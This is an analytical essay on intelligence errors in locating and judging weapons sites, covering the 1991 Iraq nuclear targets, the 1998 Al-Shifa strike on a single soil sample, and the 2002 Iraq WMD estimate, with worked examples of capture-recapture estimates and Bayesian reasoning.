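| Site | Role in the program | How planners classified it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Main research centre | Nuclear target from the start |
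| Al Qaim | Uranium mining and processing | Nuclear target from the start |
| Tarmiya | Electromagnetic enrichment | On file; later "suspected" nuclear |
| Ash Sharqat | Electromagnetic enrichment | On file; bombed as a missile facility |
| Al Atheer | Weapon design and development | Nuclear target from the last days of the war |
| Furat | Gas centrifuges | General industrial facility; not attacked |

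Even Al Qaim was easy to overlook, because its entry in the national files had no code marking it as nuclear. The air force staff for the region may not have known about it at first. More satellite passes would not have fixed that mistake. For Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, the useful step was to review known sites whose purpose was unclear, and more passes were not the obvious remedy there either.

The errors also distorted the damage assessment. At the end of the war the DIA counted eight nuclear targets and rated five destroyed, two damaged and one still operational. The seven destroyed or damaged targets were nearly all of the DIA's list but only a third of the inspectors' 21. The real fraction is uncertain, because the coalition had also destroyed Ash Sharqat, believing that it made missiles. Two days after the war, planners received a new list of eight nuclear sites to bomb if fighting resumed,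 which now included Ash Sharqat.

The survey concludes that the bombing no more than "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for a nuclear weapon. This slightly understates the damage, since Iraq lost one of its two main plants and, according to the CIA's paper, enrichment stopped when the war began. But the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that Iraq's nuclear scientists and engineers escaped virtually unharmed and that important equipment survived. Without inspectors, Iraq could have used those people and that equipment to start again.

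### How the sites came to light

After the war the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear sites and materials. On 19 April 1991 Iraq replied that it had no prohibited nuclear material, as the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* recounts. Eight days later it admitted having the material the IAEA already knew about, and it listed the buildings at Tuwaitha and the plant at Al Qaim. It left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer, Furat and several other sites.

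IAEA inspectors started work on 15 May. Iraq had already stripped the calutron equipment from its plants, buried most of it, dug it up again and begun moving it around in convoys. The inspectors could learn little from the empty buildings. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) describes a group that could find no positive evidence of what had gone on at one suspect site. But the calutrons' magnet poles were huge and hard to hide. The second inspection team tracked the equipment to military camps, where Iraqi officials repeatedly refused to let the team in. At one camp, while guards held the inspectors at the front gate, a convoy tried to leave by the back. The inspectors photographed it, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

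On 7 July, after this confrontation, Iraq issued a much longer declaration, but it still did not admit what Al Atheer was for or where it had developed its centrifuges. In late September, inspectors seized a large cache of documents on the program, which Iraq had code-named Petrochemical Project 3. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back by force, held them for about six hours and, by Iraq's later account, removed those on weapon design. Other documents that the inspectors kept proved that Al Atheer's mission was to develop and produce nuclear weapons. Iraq went on calling it a materials production centre until 21 October.

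According to the U.S. Air Force survey, defectors, inspections and further American intelligence work revealed most of the additional nuclear sites. The best-known defector, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, did not leave until August 1995. Iraq then promptly handed the IAEA more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges, according to exportcontrols.info. Kamel's departure was valuable even apart from anything he told his hosts, because Iraqi officials could no longer be sure what outsiders knew.

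Until then, Iraq had mostly admitted to an activity only after inspectors had exposed it. Its declarations therefore mostly reflected what Iraqi officials thought the inspectors knew, and were of little use for estimating what else existed.

### What became of the Osirak fuel

During talks in Baghdad from 17 to 20 August 1995, an IAEA delegation learned of a crash program that Iraq had begun shortly after invading Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq had planned to build a weapon from the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards. The fuel included the French assemblies that had survived the bombing of Osirak.

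According to the U.S. Air Force survey, Iraq had accumulated over 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium by January 1991. Iraq had itself produced at most a few grams, so this must have been reactor fuel. The amount is close to the 12.5 kilograms in the French assemblies, and the figure may leave out fuel for the Soviet-supplied reactor. John Phillips, an American weapons designer who took part in the inspections, estimated that Iraq would have needed about 35 kilograms for its bomb. The French fuel alone would have supplied about a third of that amount, although a more sophisticated design could have used less uranium.

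During the war, Iraq moved nuclear fuel and important machinery from sites such as Tuwaitha to nearby fields. It also had warehouses and burial sites for nuclear material and equipment, none of which coalition aircraft bombed, according to Health.mil's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination*. Even a target list that included every building in the program would have missed the fuel moved to the fields.

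The IAEA shipped the fresh and lightly irradiated fuel out of Iraq between November 1991 and June 1992, and the more radioactive fuel between December 1993 and February 1994. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes the agency's finding that it had fully accounted for the fuel intended for the crash program, which was possible because inspectors had known since before the war how much fuel Iraq had. Iraq's shortest route to a bomb in 1990 had started with declared material at a declared site, and inspectors closed that route by accounting for and removing the material.

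### Estimating what both lists miss

Analysts can sometimes estimate how many sites they haven't found by comparing two lists. In an invented example, a defector names 8 of a country's secret sites, and a study of purchasing records points to 6. Two sites appear on both lists, so together the sources have found 12 different sites.

The defector knew 2 of the 6 sites in the purchasing records, or one third. If the two sources are independent and no site is harder to find than another, he probably knows about a third of all the sites too. His 8 sites would then be a third of the total:

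8 × 6 / 2 = 24

The estimate implies that 12 sites are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it and count how many marked fish are in the next.

With lists this short, the estimate is very rough. If the lists had one site in common instead of two, it would double to 48, and if they had three, it would fall to 16. A common correction for small samples adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives 20.

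The more serious problem is that a well-hidden site tends to be missing from both sources, and a larger sample would not fix this. Suppose the country also has 16 sites so secret that neither the defector nor the purchasing records could have revealed them. The lists would still contain 8 and 6 sites and share 2, so the estimate would still be 24, although the true total would be 40.

The estimate is also too low when hidden sites are merely harder to find. Suppose there are 40 sites, 20 ordinary and 20 well hidden, and each of two sources has a 50 percent chance of finding any ordinary site and a 10 percent chance of finding any hidden one. On average, each list will contain 12 sites, and the two will share about 5.2, nearly all of them ordinary. The formula gives a total of about 28 sites instead of 40, because both sources tend to find the same easy sites, and a larger overlap between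 the lists lowers the estimate.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one source covers only the north of a country and the other only the south, their lists will have almost no sites in common, and the formula will imply a vast number of missing sites. The estimate also rises if analysts don't notice that two names refer to one place, or if a list includes factories unrelated to the program.

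Iraq shows how badly the method can fail. The coalition's nuclear target list of 16 January 1991 named two sites, Tuwaitha and Al Qaim, and Iraq's declaration of 27 April named the same two. From these lists, the method would have estimated a total of 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 sites, when there were at least 21. The lists matched because Iraq was declaring what outsiders already knew. An owner who can guess what is on the other list can choose how much his own overlaps with it, so the method needs sources that he doesn't control.

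Inspectors later tried a different check, visiting sites because they were capable of banned work. According to the United Nations (1997), joint teams had carried out more than 40 such inspections since 1996 and found nothing prohibited. If they had picked 40 sites at random and never overlooked anything, this result would suggest, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 7 percent of all capable sites were being used for banned work. That is useful, but in a country with 300 capable sites (another invented number), 7 percent would still be 21 sites.

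Analysts can also test a target list against the steps needed to make a bomb. A uranium bomb requires ore, a plant to convert it into a form that can be enriched, an enrichment plant and a weapon design. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, the evidence that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium was compelling by January 1991. Yet the nuclear targets were an ore-processing site and the research centre at Tuwaitha. Unless Iraq was doing everything else at Tuwaitha, the list had to be missing a conversion plant, an enrichment plant and a weapons laboratory. The survey found little sign that anyone had asked how far Iraqi concealment might undermine the bombing.

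This comparison gives only a minimum number of missing sites, because it cannot reveal a duplicate such as the second calutron plant at Ash Sharqat. It also works only if the program exists. An analyst who is sure that it does can mistake every gap in the evidence for a hidden site, and in 2002 American agencies credited Iraq with weapons programs it no longer had.

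## Testing a single soil sample: Sudan's Al-Shifa factory, 1998

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. US officials believed that the factory made an ingredient of the nerve agent VX and that Osama bin Laden had helped finance it. In Iraq in 1991, planners had missed most of the sites that mattered. The planners of the Al-Shifa strike had an exact location and a laboratory result from soil that a CIA operative had collected outside the factory. But the test could show only what was in the soil. The planners had to infer what the factory did and for whom, and they inferred more than the sample could support.

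### From the embassies to the factory

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, killing 224 people. *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes what followed. The CIA had been watching an al-Qaeda cell in Nairobi for a year and soon established that bin Laden was responsible. On 8 August CIA director George Tenet reported that terrorist leaders would gather at a camp near Khowst in Afghanistan. President Clinton's senior advisers quickly agreed to attack the gathering but argued about whether to hit targets outside Afghanistan too.

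Two of the possible targets were in Sudan, where bin Laden had lived until May 1996. One was a tannery that officials believed he owned. Clinton took it off the list because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people without doing bin Laden much harm. The other was Al-Shifa, which intelligence reports claimed was making a nerve gas precursor with bin Laden's money. Advocates of a strike argued that destroying it would make a later gas attack less likely. Officials had feared such an attack since 1995, when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway.

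On 5 August, two days before the bombings, the staff of Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote that bin Laden "almost certainly has access to VX produced at a plant in Sudan". The 9/11 Commission's *Notes* cite emails from Steven Simon for this, and he later defended the strike in print. Senior State Department officials thought they had reached a similar conclusion independently. The Commission found that they and Clarke's staff had probably relied on the same report, in which case their agreement was not additional evidence.

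Mary McCarthy, who oversaw intelligence programs on the National Security Council staff, was more cautious. On 11 August she told Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility" before seriously considering any options. She called the link to bin Laden "rather uncertain at this point". Attorney General Janet Reno worried about attacking two Muslim countries at once, and later recalled feeling that the "premise kept shifting". Clinton and all his principal advisers had nevertheless agreed to strike Al-Shifa by the early hours of 20 August, and the missiles killed a guard there.

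### What the soil could show

EMPTA (O-ethyl methylphosphonothioic acid) forms near the end of one process for making VX. Jonathan Tucker, a chemical weapons specialist, called it "about as close to VX as you can get without having a toxic chemical" in the Los Angeles Times' *Sudan Link to Illegal Arms Long Suspected*. He thought finding it at the site would prove that someone there had made or stored VX, or at least its precursors.

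American officials released few details of the test. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), an article in the American Chemical Society's magazine, reported that the CIA had supposedly taken the sample two months before the strike and analysed it a month later. Critics complained that only one laboratory had analysed the sample. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States refused to let an independent laboratory test the soil and rejected Sudan's calls for a Security Council investigation.

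The laboratory could have mistaken another chemical for EMPTA. Some early critics suggested Fonofos, a farm insecticide. Bizzigotti (1998), a chemist at the research organization Mitretek, replied in an online newsgroup that a field test might confuse the two, but a proper laboratory probably would not. Someone could also have contaminated or switched the soil. Simon and his former White House colleague Daniel Benjamin, writing in The New York Review of Books in December 2001, conceded that a lone operative with a bag of soil could hardly prove that nobody had tampered with it. They answered that intelligence work cannot meet courtroom standards, which is true, but a switched sample would mislead analysts just as much as a jury.

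Another dispute was whether EMPTA had innocent uses. On the day of the strike, a senior intelligence official told reporters "with high confidence" that Al-Shifa produced a precursor unique to VX. A spokesman for the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty banning them, said that EMPTA could have limited commercial uses, such as killing fungus. The World Socialist Web Site (1998), a partisan outlet that opposed the strike, relayed his remark from a newspaper. The CIA insisted that EMPTA had no commercial use. Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, thought the chemical could conceivably exist for other reasons, but that none plausibly explained its presence at this spot, according to a passage that Benjamin and Simon quote. On this point the critics' case is weak, because a possible use for EMPTA somewhere in the world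 does not explain why it would be in the soil beside a drug factory.

The chemical's short life poses a harder problem for the CIA. Rouhi describes tests in which a European laboratory, working for the factory's owner, Salah Idris, added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and measured how much it could recover. A considerable amount had broken down after one day, and less than 2 percent remained after five. At that rate, less than one ten-billionth would remain after a month (0.02 to the sixth power). Cold, dry storage might have preserved the CIA's sample much better, but the government has not explained how it stored the soil.

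EMPTA breaks down into EMPA, a related compound that probably lasts for years. British scientists found the equivalent residue of sarin in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after a chemical attack. So if Al-Shifa had made EMPTA, investigators could have expected to find EMPA in the ruins. The samples Idris commissioned contained neither compound.

Thomas Tullius, the head of chemistry at Boston University, presented what was apparently the same study to reporters. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Benjamin objected that Idris was suing the United States, that Tullius had never visited the site or published his findings, and that firefighters and seasonal rains had washed the ground before anyone sampled it. These are good reasons to give the result less weight, though four years of weather had not removed the residue from the Kurdish village. Idris's samples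 also came from the remains of the factory, while the CIA's came from outside it, so his result is stronger evidence against production in the factory than against the CIA's finding.

### How one sample supported several claims

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military agency. In April 2000, after reading how Tenet had disciplined those responsible, Clinton asked whether the CIA had also picked the wrong target in Sudan. The missiles in Khartoum had hit the intended building, so a reply had to defend the planners' judgment of what the factory was for.

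In *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, Clarke and McCarthy (2000) sent Berger a draft of that reply, which the government has since declassified. The draft opens with what look like separate findings: physical evidence of chemical weapons activity; the intelligence agencies' judgment that Al-Shifa was part of the Military Industries Corporation (MIC), the state body that oversaw Sudan's chemical weapons programs; and, "by inference", the factory's association with bin Laden.

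Two pages later, the draft explains how the agencies had connected the factory to the MIC. They had inferred the connection from the soil sample, from the MIC's role in chemical weapons work and from bin Laden's links to the MIC, including money he had given it. Written out, the reasoning was roughly this:

1. Soil from beside Al-Shifa contained EMPTA, so the factory was involved with chemical weapons.
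2. The MIC ran Sudan's chemical weapons work, so the factory was probably part of the MIC.
3. Bin Laden had given the MIC money, so he was probably connected to the factory.

Each step is reasonable if the one before it is right. But an official who receives only the conclusions can be misled. He hears that there was a VX precursor just outside the factory and that the factory belonged to the military body in charge of chemical weapons, and he thinks the second report supports the first, when it was partly derived from it. This is circular inference, in which a conclusion drawn from a piece of evidence is taken as confirmation of that evidence. If the sample was wrong, the case for the MIC link largely collapsed too. The draft nevertheless lists the "strong physical evidence" and the judgment about the MIC side by side among Berger's reasons for still believing in the strike, although it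 describes the suspicions as "somewhat inferential". The released copy lacks its second page, which may have contained other evidence.

The sample also supported the alleged link to Iraq. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that only Iraq was using this recipe for VX. The EMPTA in the soil was the evidence that anyone was using it in Sudan. Other evidence of the link did not depend on the sample. Clarke and McCarthy reported that Iraqi chemical warfare personnel were working in Khartoum and that Al-Shifa's officials had met people from Iraq's VX program. Officials also believed that Emad Ani, whom they described as the father of Iraq's chemical weapons program, had visited the factory, possibly for its opening in 1996.

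A drug company could have had an ordinary reason for dealing with Iraq. In January 1998 Al-Shifa won a $199,000 contract to supply Iraq with veterinary medicine under a UN program. The company never delivered the medicine. That might mean the contract was a cover, but the factory was destroyed only seven months after winning it.

The evidence linking bin Laden directly to the factory did not depend on the soil sample either. One of his money managers, who had defected to Saudi Arabia in early 1998, claimed that bin Laden had invested in Al-Shifa, and a separate source alleged that he owned it. The factory's general manager lived in a house that bin Laden had once occupied, but this is weak evidence because someone would have moved in after bin Laden left Sudan. The two sources' claims are stronger evidence, but they differ on the size of his stake and concern who paid for the factory rather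 than what it made.

Anyone who claimed that bin Laden owned Al-Shifa in 1998 had to account for Idris's ownership, but Clarke and McCarthy acknowledge that the US government did not know at the time of the bombing that the factory had passed to Idris. Later sources called him a front man for bin Laden and even a member of al-Qaeda's ruling council, though a few denied any link. These reports came after the strike, so they cannot have justified the decision to launch it.

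The Treasury froze Idris's assets after the strike and released them months later, when he sued. Many journalists took the release as an admission of error. Benjamin and Simon report that officials gave up the case to avoid revealing secret intelligence in court. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves the allegations untested. According to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), Kroll Associates, a private investigation firm working for Idris, found only ordinary security at the factory and no evidence of secret activity.

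### What officials took back

Within weeks of the strike, officials had corrected or weakened several of their claims.

| Claim or assumption in August 1998 | What officials later acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Al-Shifa was simply a chemical plant | It made human and veterinary medicines |
| It produced chemical weapons | The evidence showed only the presence of EMPTA |
| Bin Laden had close financial ties to it | They had exaggerated the connection |
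| They knew who owned it | They had not known that Idris had taken it over |
| EMPTA there had no innocent explanation | Not withdrawn; the April 2000 draft repeats it |

The mistake about the products came from a failure to pass on intelligence. According to Benjamin and Simon, the CIA knew that Al-Shifa made medicines, but Berger and the cabinet never received that information. It was also easy to get in Khartoum. Later in 1998, Michael Barletta, a researcher at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, gathered press reports that described the factory as the largest of six pharmaceutical plants in the city, with more than 300 employees. It made drugs for malaria, tuberculosis and diabetes, and reportedly met 50 to 60 percent of Sudan's pharmaceutical needs. Sudan circulated his study at the United Nations with the *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative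 of the Sudan*.

The factory's large output of ordinary drugs and its apparent openness should have lowered the estimated probability that it was a secret weapons plant, but neither ruled it out. Iraq had used dual-use plants for chemical weapons, so a factory that made medicines could also have made precursors. Tom Carnaffin, a British manager who worked for the previous owners until December 1996, told the Los Angeles Times that visitors had free access, but he left a year and a half before the CIA reportedly took its sample.

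As the bin Laden link weakened, officials talked more about Iraq. Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Changes Explanation of Sudan Bombing* noted the change days after the strike. Whitfield (1998), a Republican congressman, told Congress in *Disturbing New Details in Aftermath of U.S. Embassy Bombings* that senior officials now conceded they had no evidence for their claims. The New York Times article he was quoting was milder, reporting that the officials' case "relied on inference, as well as evidence".

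Whitfield's speech also helps explain why the sample mattered so much. American diplomats and spies had left Sudan more than two years earlier. In January 1996 the CIA withdrew more than 100 reports on threats to Americans there because it concluded that an outside source had fabricated them. With few reliable informants left, American officials must have been relieved to have a physical sample.

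### The other site in Khartoum

Benjamin and Simon found support for the strike in the testimony of Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, at the 2001 embassy bombing trial in New York. He described going to a building in Hilat Koko, a district of Khartoum, in 1993 or early 1994. Companions told him that al-Qaeda was helping Sudan's government make chemical weapons there. His account was secondhand, and he had fled bin Laden's organization after stealing from it and had a plea agreement with the prosecutors. But he had belonged to al-Qaeda almost from the start, and his account is real evidence that the group was interested in chemical weapons.

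Al-Fadl's testimony is much weaker evidence about Al-Shifa, which was a few miles away and officially opened two years after the visit. UN inspectors looking for Iraqi weapons work abroad had also suspected a different site in Khartoum, smaller and more heavily guarded than Al-Shifa. Benjamin and Simon accept that, given his testimony, the United States may have hit the wrong target. They still find it most plausible that both sites were involved, because EMPTA could have been made at one and moved to the other. But their only evidence that Al-Shifa was involved is the soil sample, so the testimony cannot confirm the sample.

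### How much a positive test should change an estimate

A positive test is more likely to be correct if the suspicion was already strong and if innocent sites rarely test positive. As an invented example, suppose that before testing, officials see a 5 percent chance that a suspicious factory makes a VX precursor. Suppose also that the soil test comes back positive at 90 percent of factories that make the precursor and at 5 percent of those that don't.

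Out of 1,000 such factories, 50 make the precursor and 45 of them test positive. Of the 950 that don't make it, 47.5 test positive on average. A positive result therefore comes from a guilty factory 45 times in 92.5, or about 49 percent of the time:

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

If only 1 percent of innocent factories test positive, the answer rises to about 83 percent. The table shows the results for other starting estimates and false-positive rates, with the detection rate still at 90 percent.

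| Chance before the test | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 15% | 8% |
| 5% | 83% | 49% | 32% |
| 20% | 96% | 82% | 69% |

The false-positive rate is easy to underestimate because it covers more than laboratory error. A correct finding of EMPTA is still a false positive for production if someone only stored the chemical at the factory or spilled it from a passing truck. Suppose a sample from an innocent factory has a 1 percent chance of testing positive because the laboratory misidentified a chemical, 1 percent because the sample was contaminated or switched, 1 percent because the chemical had a legitimate use, and 2 percent because someone else stored or transported it there. The false-positive rate is then about 5 percent, so a positive result from a laboratory that is wrong only once in 100 tests can still leave the chance of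 production at 49 percent.

Storage might also have justified a strike. An official who would bomb a storage site can count one as a true positive, but he then has to ask whether the chemical was still there two months after the sample was taken. The official who briefed reporters had claimed with high confidence that Al-Shifa was a production site, but Pillar wrote that the intelligence did not show what role, if any, it had played in a VX program, whether production, storage or occasional transshipment.

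The 90 percent detection rate may also be too high for a chemical that decays within days. With a 30 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false-positive rate, the chance of production after a positive test falls to 24 percent. In the CIA's favour, Pillar reports that samples from other suspicious sites in Sudan did not contain the chemical, which makes a widespread pesticide or a generally contaminated laboratory less likely. A mistake could still have affected only one sample, and testing more sites makes at least one such mistake more likely. With a 5 percent false-positive rate, testing ten innocent sites has a 40 percent chance of producing at least one positive.

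The same arithmetic shows how circular inference inflates confidence. In the original example, a positive test multiplies the odds of guilt by 18 (90 divided by 5). An official who treats the judgment about the MIC as a second, independent finding of equal strength would multiply by 18 again, raising the probability of guilt from 49 to about 94 percent without any new evidence. A second sample with its own collector and laboratory could have justified that increase if it was positive, or lowered the estimate to about 9 percent if it was negative. American agencies reformed their source checking only after a larger failure, over Iraq.

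### Berger's argument

Berger told the 9/11 Commission that he had imagined sparing Al-Shifa and then seeing nerve gas in a New York subway two weeks later. His argument is serious because Bin Laden had just killed 224 people, had reportedly spoken of wanting a "Hiroshima", and appeared to have other attacks under way. If thousands of lives could be lost, a 49 percent chance that the factory makes a VX precursor could justify destroying it, and perhaps a 10 percent chance could too. Benjamin made the same case, writing that Clinton could not wait for courtroom evidence that might never arrive.

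But the argument also depends on how likely the strike was to prevent such an attack. If bin Laden already had access to finished VX, as Clarke's staff believed, he might have kept some elsewhere. Pillar noted that the intelligence did not point to any specific plan by bin Laden to use chemicals. Officials timed the strikes in Afghanistan to the meeting near Khowst, but no published evidence shows that the factory had to be hit by a particular date. They could have bombed the camps and kept gathering intelligence on Al-Shifa, as McCarthy had in effect advised nine days earlier. Collecting a second sample would have put an operative at risk, and waiting would also have carried some danger, but the danger Berger described was not a reason to strike both countries on the same day.

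Berger also weighed the risks without knowing about the medicines. The main harm from being wrong was the loss of perhaps half of Sudan's drug supply. Benjamin and Simon concede that the United States never offered to replace it.

Clinton, Berger, Tenet and Clarke all told the Commission that they still thought the decision was right, citing the soil sample. McCarthy had changed her mind by April 2000, when she and Clarke judged that the CIA's claim was, on balance, valid. The Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to corroborate the CIA's claim. The owner's tests are too weak to prove the CIA wrong, but the public case that Al-Shifa made a VX precursor still rests on the one sample.

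## Deciding whether a weapons program exists: Iraq, 2002–2003

The main judgment about each type of Iraqi weapon turned out to depend heavily on a single item. The nuclear judgment depended on a shipment of aluminum tubes, the biological judgment on one defector, and the chemical judgment on one kind of truck. The overall case that Iraq had revived its weapons programs had looked much broader than the case against Al-Shifa, which rested on one soil sample, because it drew on satellite images, defectors, intercepts and purchasing records.

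In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. US intelligence agencies had never written one devoted to that subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report. They issued the estimate on 1 October. A US-led coalition invaded in March 2003, and the Iraq Survey Group then searched the country for the weapons.

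### The estimate and the findings

The table compares the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002) with the Survey Group's findings. The findings and confidence levels come from the *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had asked to explain the failure.

| Subject | October 2002 estimate | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its program and would probably have a weapon within the decade (moderate confidence) | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
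| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and mobile plants to make more (high confidence) | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991–1992; no evidence of mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq had agents (high confidence), probably 100–500 tonnes, and was making more | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991; no credible sign of later production |
| Drones | Probably meant to deliver biological agents | Meant for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
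| Scud missiles | Up to a few dozen hidden | None after 1991 |
| Newer missiles | Range beyond the UN limit of 150 kilometres | Correct |

The Iraq Survey Group's findings have limits too. The group warned that detainees could attribute acts to people who were dead or had fled, and that it could question only a few senior officials on some subjects. But it could also enter the sites and read the regime's papers, and this evidence generally supported the denials. The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to resume some of the work once UN sanctions ended.

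The classified estimate contained more doubt than its headline judgments suggest. Analysts admitted that they had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) dissented on the nuclear program, finding no "compelling case" for a comprehensive effort to build a weapon. The public got a shorter paper three days later, with almost identical key judgments, according to *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, another chapter of the Senate report. But the public version omitted words such as "We judge", as the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* shows, so analysts' opinions read like established facts.

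### The aluminum tubes

*Intelligence Community Analysis of Iraq's Nuclear Program*, also from the Senate report, recounts that the agencies reviewed the program for the National Security Council in December 2000 and still saw no major steps toward rebuilding it. Three months later they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminum alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA concluded that the tubes were centrifuge rotors. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were casings for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre artillery rocket.

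Analysts could have checked whether the tubes suited the Nasser 81 rocket. The tubes had the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness as those Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996 as rocket parts. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center nevertheless judged it "highly unlikely" that they were meant for rockets. The WMD Commission found that the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the Nasser 81's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had published them within the government in August 2001. Because the center was the recognised authority on conventional weapons, its mistake made the CIA more confident that the tubes were not for rockets.

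The CIA also turned down an easy check. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The agency refused in early September 2002, saying it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

It was harder to judge whether the tubes suited centrifuges. Every agency agreed that someone could make them work, but they would have worked badly. Iraq's prototype from before the 1991 war could do four to five times as much enrichment as a centrifuge built from these tubes. Making one bomb a year would have required 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no state seeking a weapon had ever run that many. The quantity made much more sense for ammunition. INR also noted that the buyers made unusually little effort to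 keep the purchases secret.

The analysts who favoured centrifuges had moved from saying the tubes "could be used for" centrifuges to saying they "are intended for" that purpose. The tubes' dimensions exactly matched those of Iraq's existing rocket tubes, which was to be expected if Iraq wanted rockets but a remarkable coincidence if it wanted centrifuges, unless it had chosen the dimensions as a disguise. The CIA called the rocket explanation a "cover story", but if Iraq would have bought the same tubes for either purpose, the purchase could hardly be "compelling evidence" for one of them.

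Some evidence fit the rocket explanation poorly. Iraq demanded more precise manufacturing than its earlier rockets had needed, yet accepted lower-quality local tubes shortly before the war. The Survey Group attributed this mostly to bureaucracy, concluding that engineers who feared a demanding boss had tightened the specifications to appear to be fixing the rocket's inaccuracy. That is plausible. An analyst in 2002 could hardly have guessed it, but could have measured a rocket to check whether the tubes matched.

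### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The 2002 estimate stated that Iraq had biological weapons, whereas earlier estimates had judged only that it could have them. The 2002 judgment depended on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated almost 100 reports in which he described mobile plants for making biological agents.

American officers could not question him. The foreign intelligence service that handled him passed on what he said and claimed that he would not speak to Americans and knew no English. A Defense Department officer who managed to meet him in May 2000 found that he spoke excellent English and was badly hungover. The DIA's human intelligence branch did not try to check his background. It regarded itself as a "conduit" and left his credibility to the analysts, who could judge whether the laboratories he described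 would work but had no way to tell if he had seen one.

His story also had problems. In 2001 two foreign services noted that satellite images of the site he described showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took. Analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. In April 2002 another service told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, although it was still inclined to believe much of what he said.

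The estimate cited multiple sources for its claim about the mobile plants. Besides Curveball, three sources each provided a single report. One was a defector introduced by an exile group, the Iraqi National Congress. The DIA warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but never recalled his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another source retracted his account after the war.

In December 2002 a CIA operations officer and a weapons analyst argued over whether anyone should rely on Curveball. When the officer raised doubts, the analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically sound and supported by other evidence. The officer answered that the supporting evidence showed only that Curveball had been to the place. The officer had the better argument, because a photograph confirming a building's position shows that the source, or someone he has talked to, knows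 the building, but does little to confirm his account of what goes on inside.

Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 without hearing of these doubts. The officer's superior says he warned both the CIA's deputy director and its director, George Tenet. The deputy director doesn't remember this, and Tenet says no such conversation took place.

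After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret work began. He also claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports in May.

By then Curveball had influenced other judgments too. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. Curveball's reports moved them back toward believing it did, because they reasoned that a state hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones as well.

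### The tanker trucks

From March 2002, satellite images showed trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots in Iraq. Analysts recognised some of them as "Samarra-type" tankers, which had regularly accompanied chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the 1991 war. They also noticed unusual security and, at one site, freshly graded soil. From these indicators they reasoned in steps:

1. Samarra-type trucks at a depot meant that Iraq was moving chemical weapons there.
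2. The number of such movements meant that Iraq had already distributed chemical weapons to its forces.
3. To have done so, Iraq must have resumed production within the past year.

The conclusion depended on the trucks being there for chemical weapons, but they could also have been carrying water or standing by in case of fire. Like a positive soil test, a truck sighting is good evidence of chemical weapons only if such trucks seldom appear at sites without them. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined Al Musayyib, one of the sites with the strongest indicators, and used interviews with its former commanders. They concluded that the trucks had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

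The apparent increase in activity was also doubtful, because American satellites had started taking more pictures. Until 2000 they had photographed Iraq mostly to support patrols of the no-fly zones. Coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002. Much of the expansion came in March 2002, the month analysts began to see the new truck movements. The analysts did not know how much the coverage had changed.

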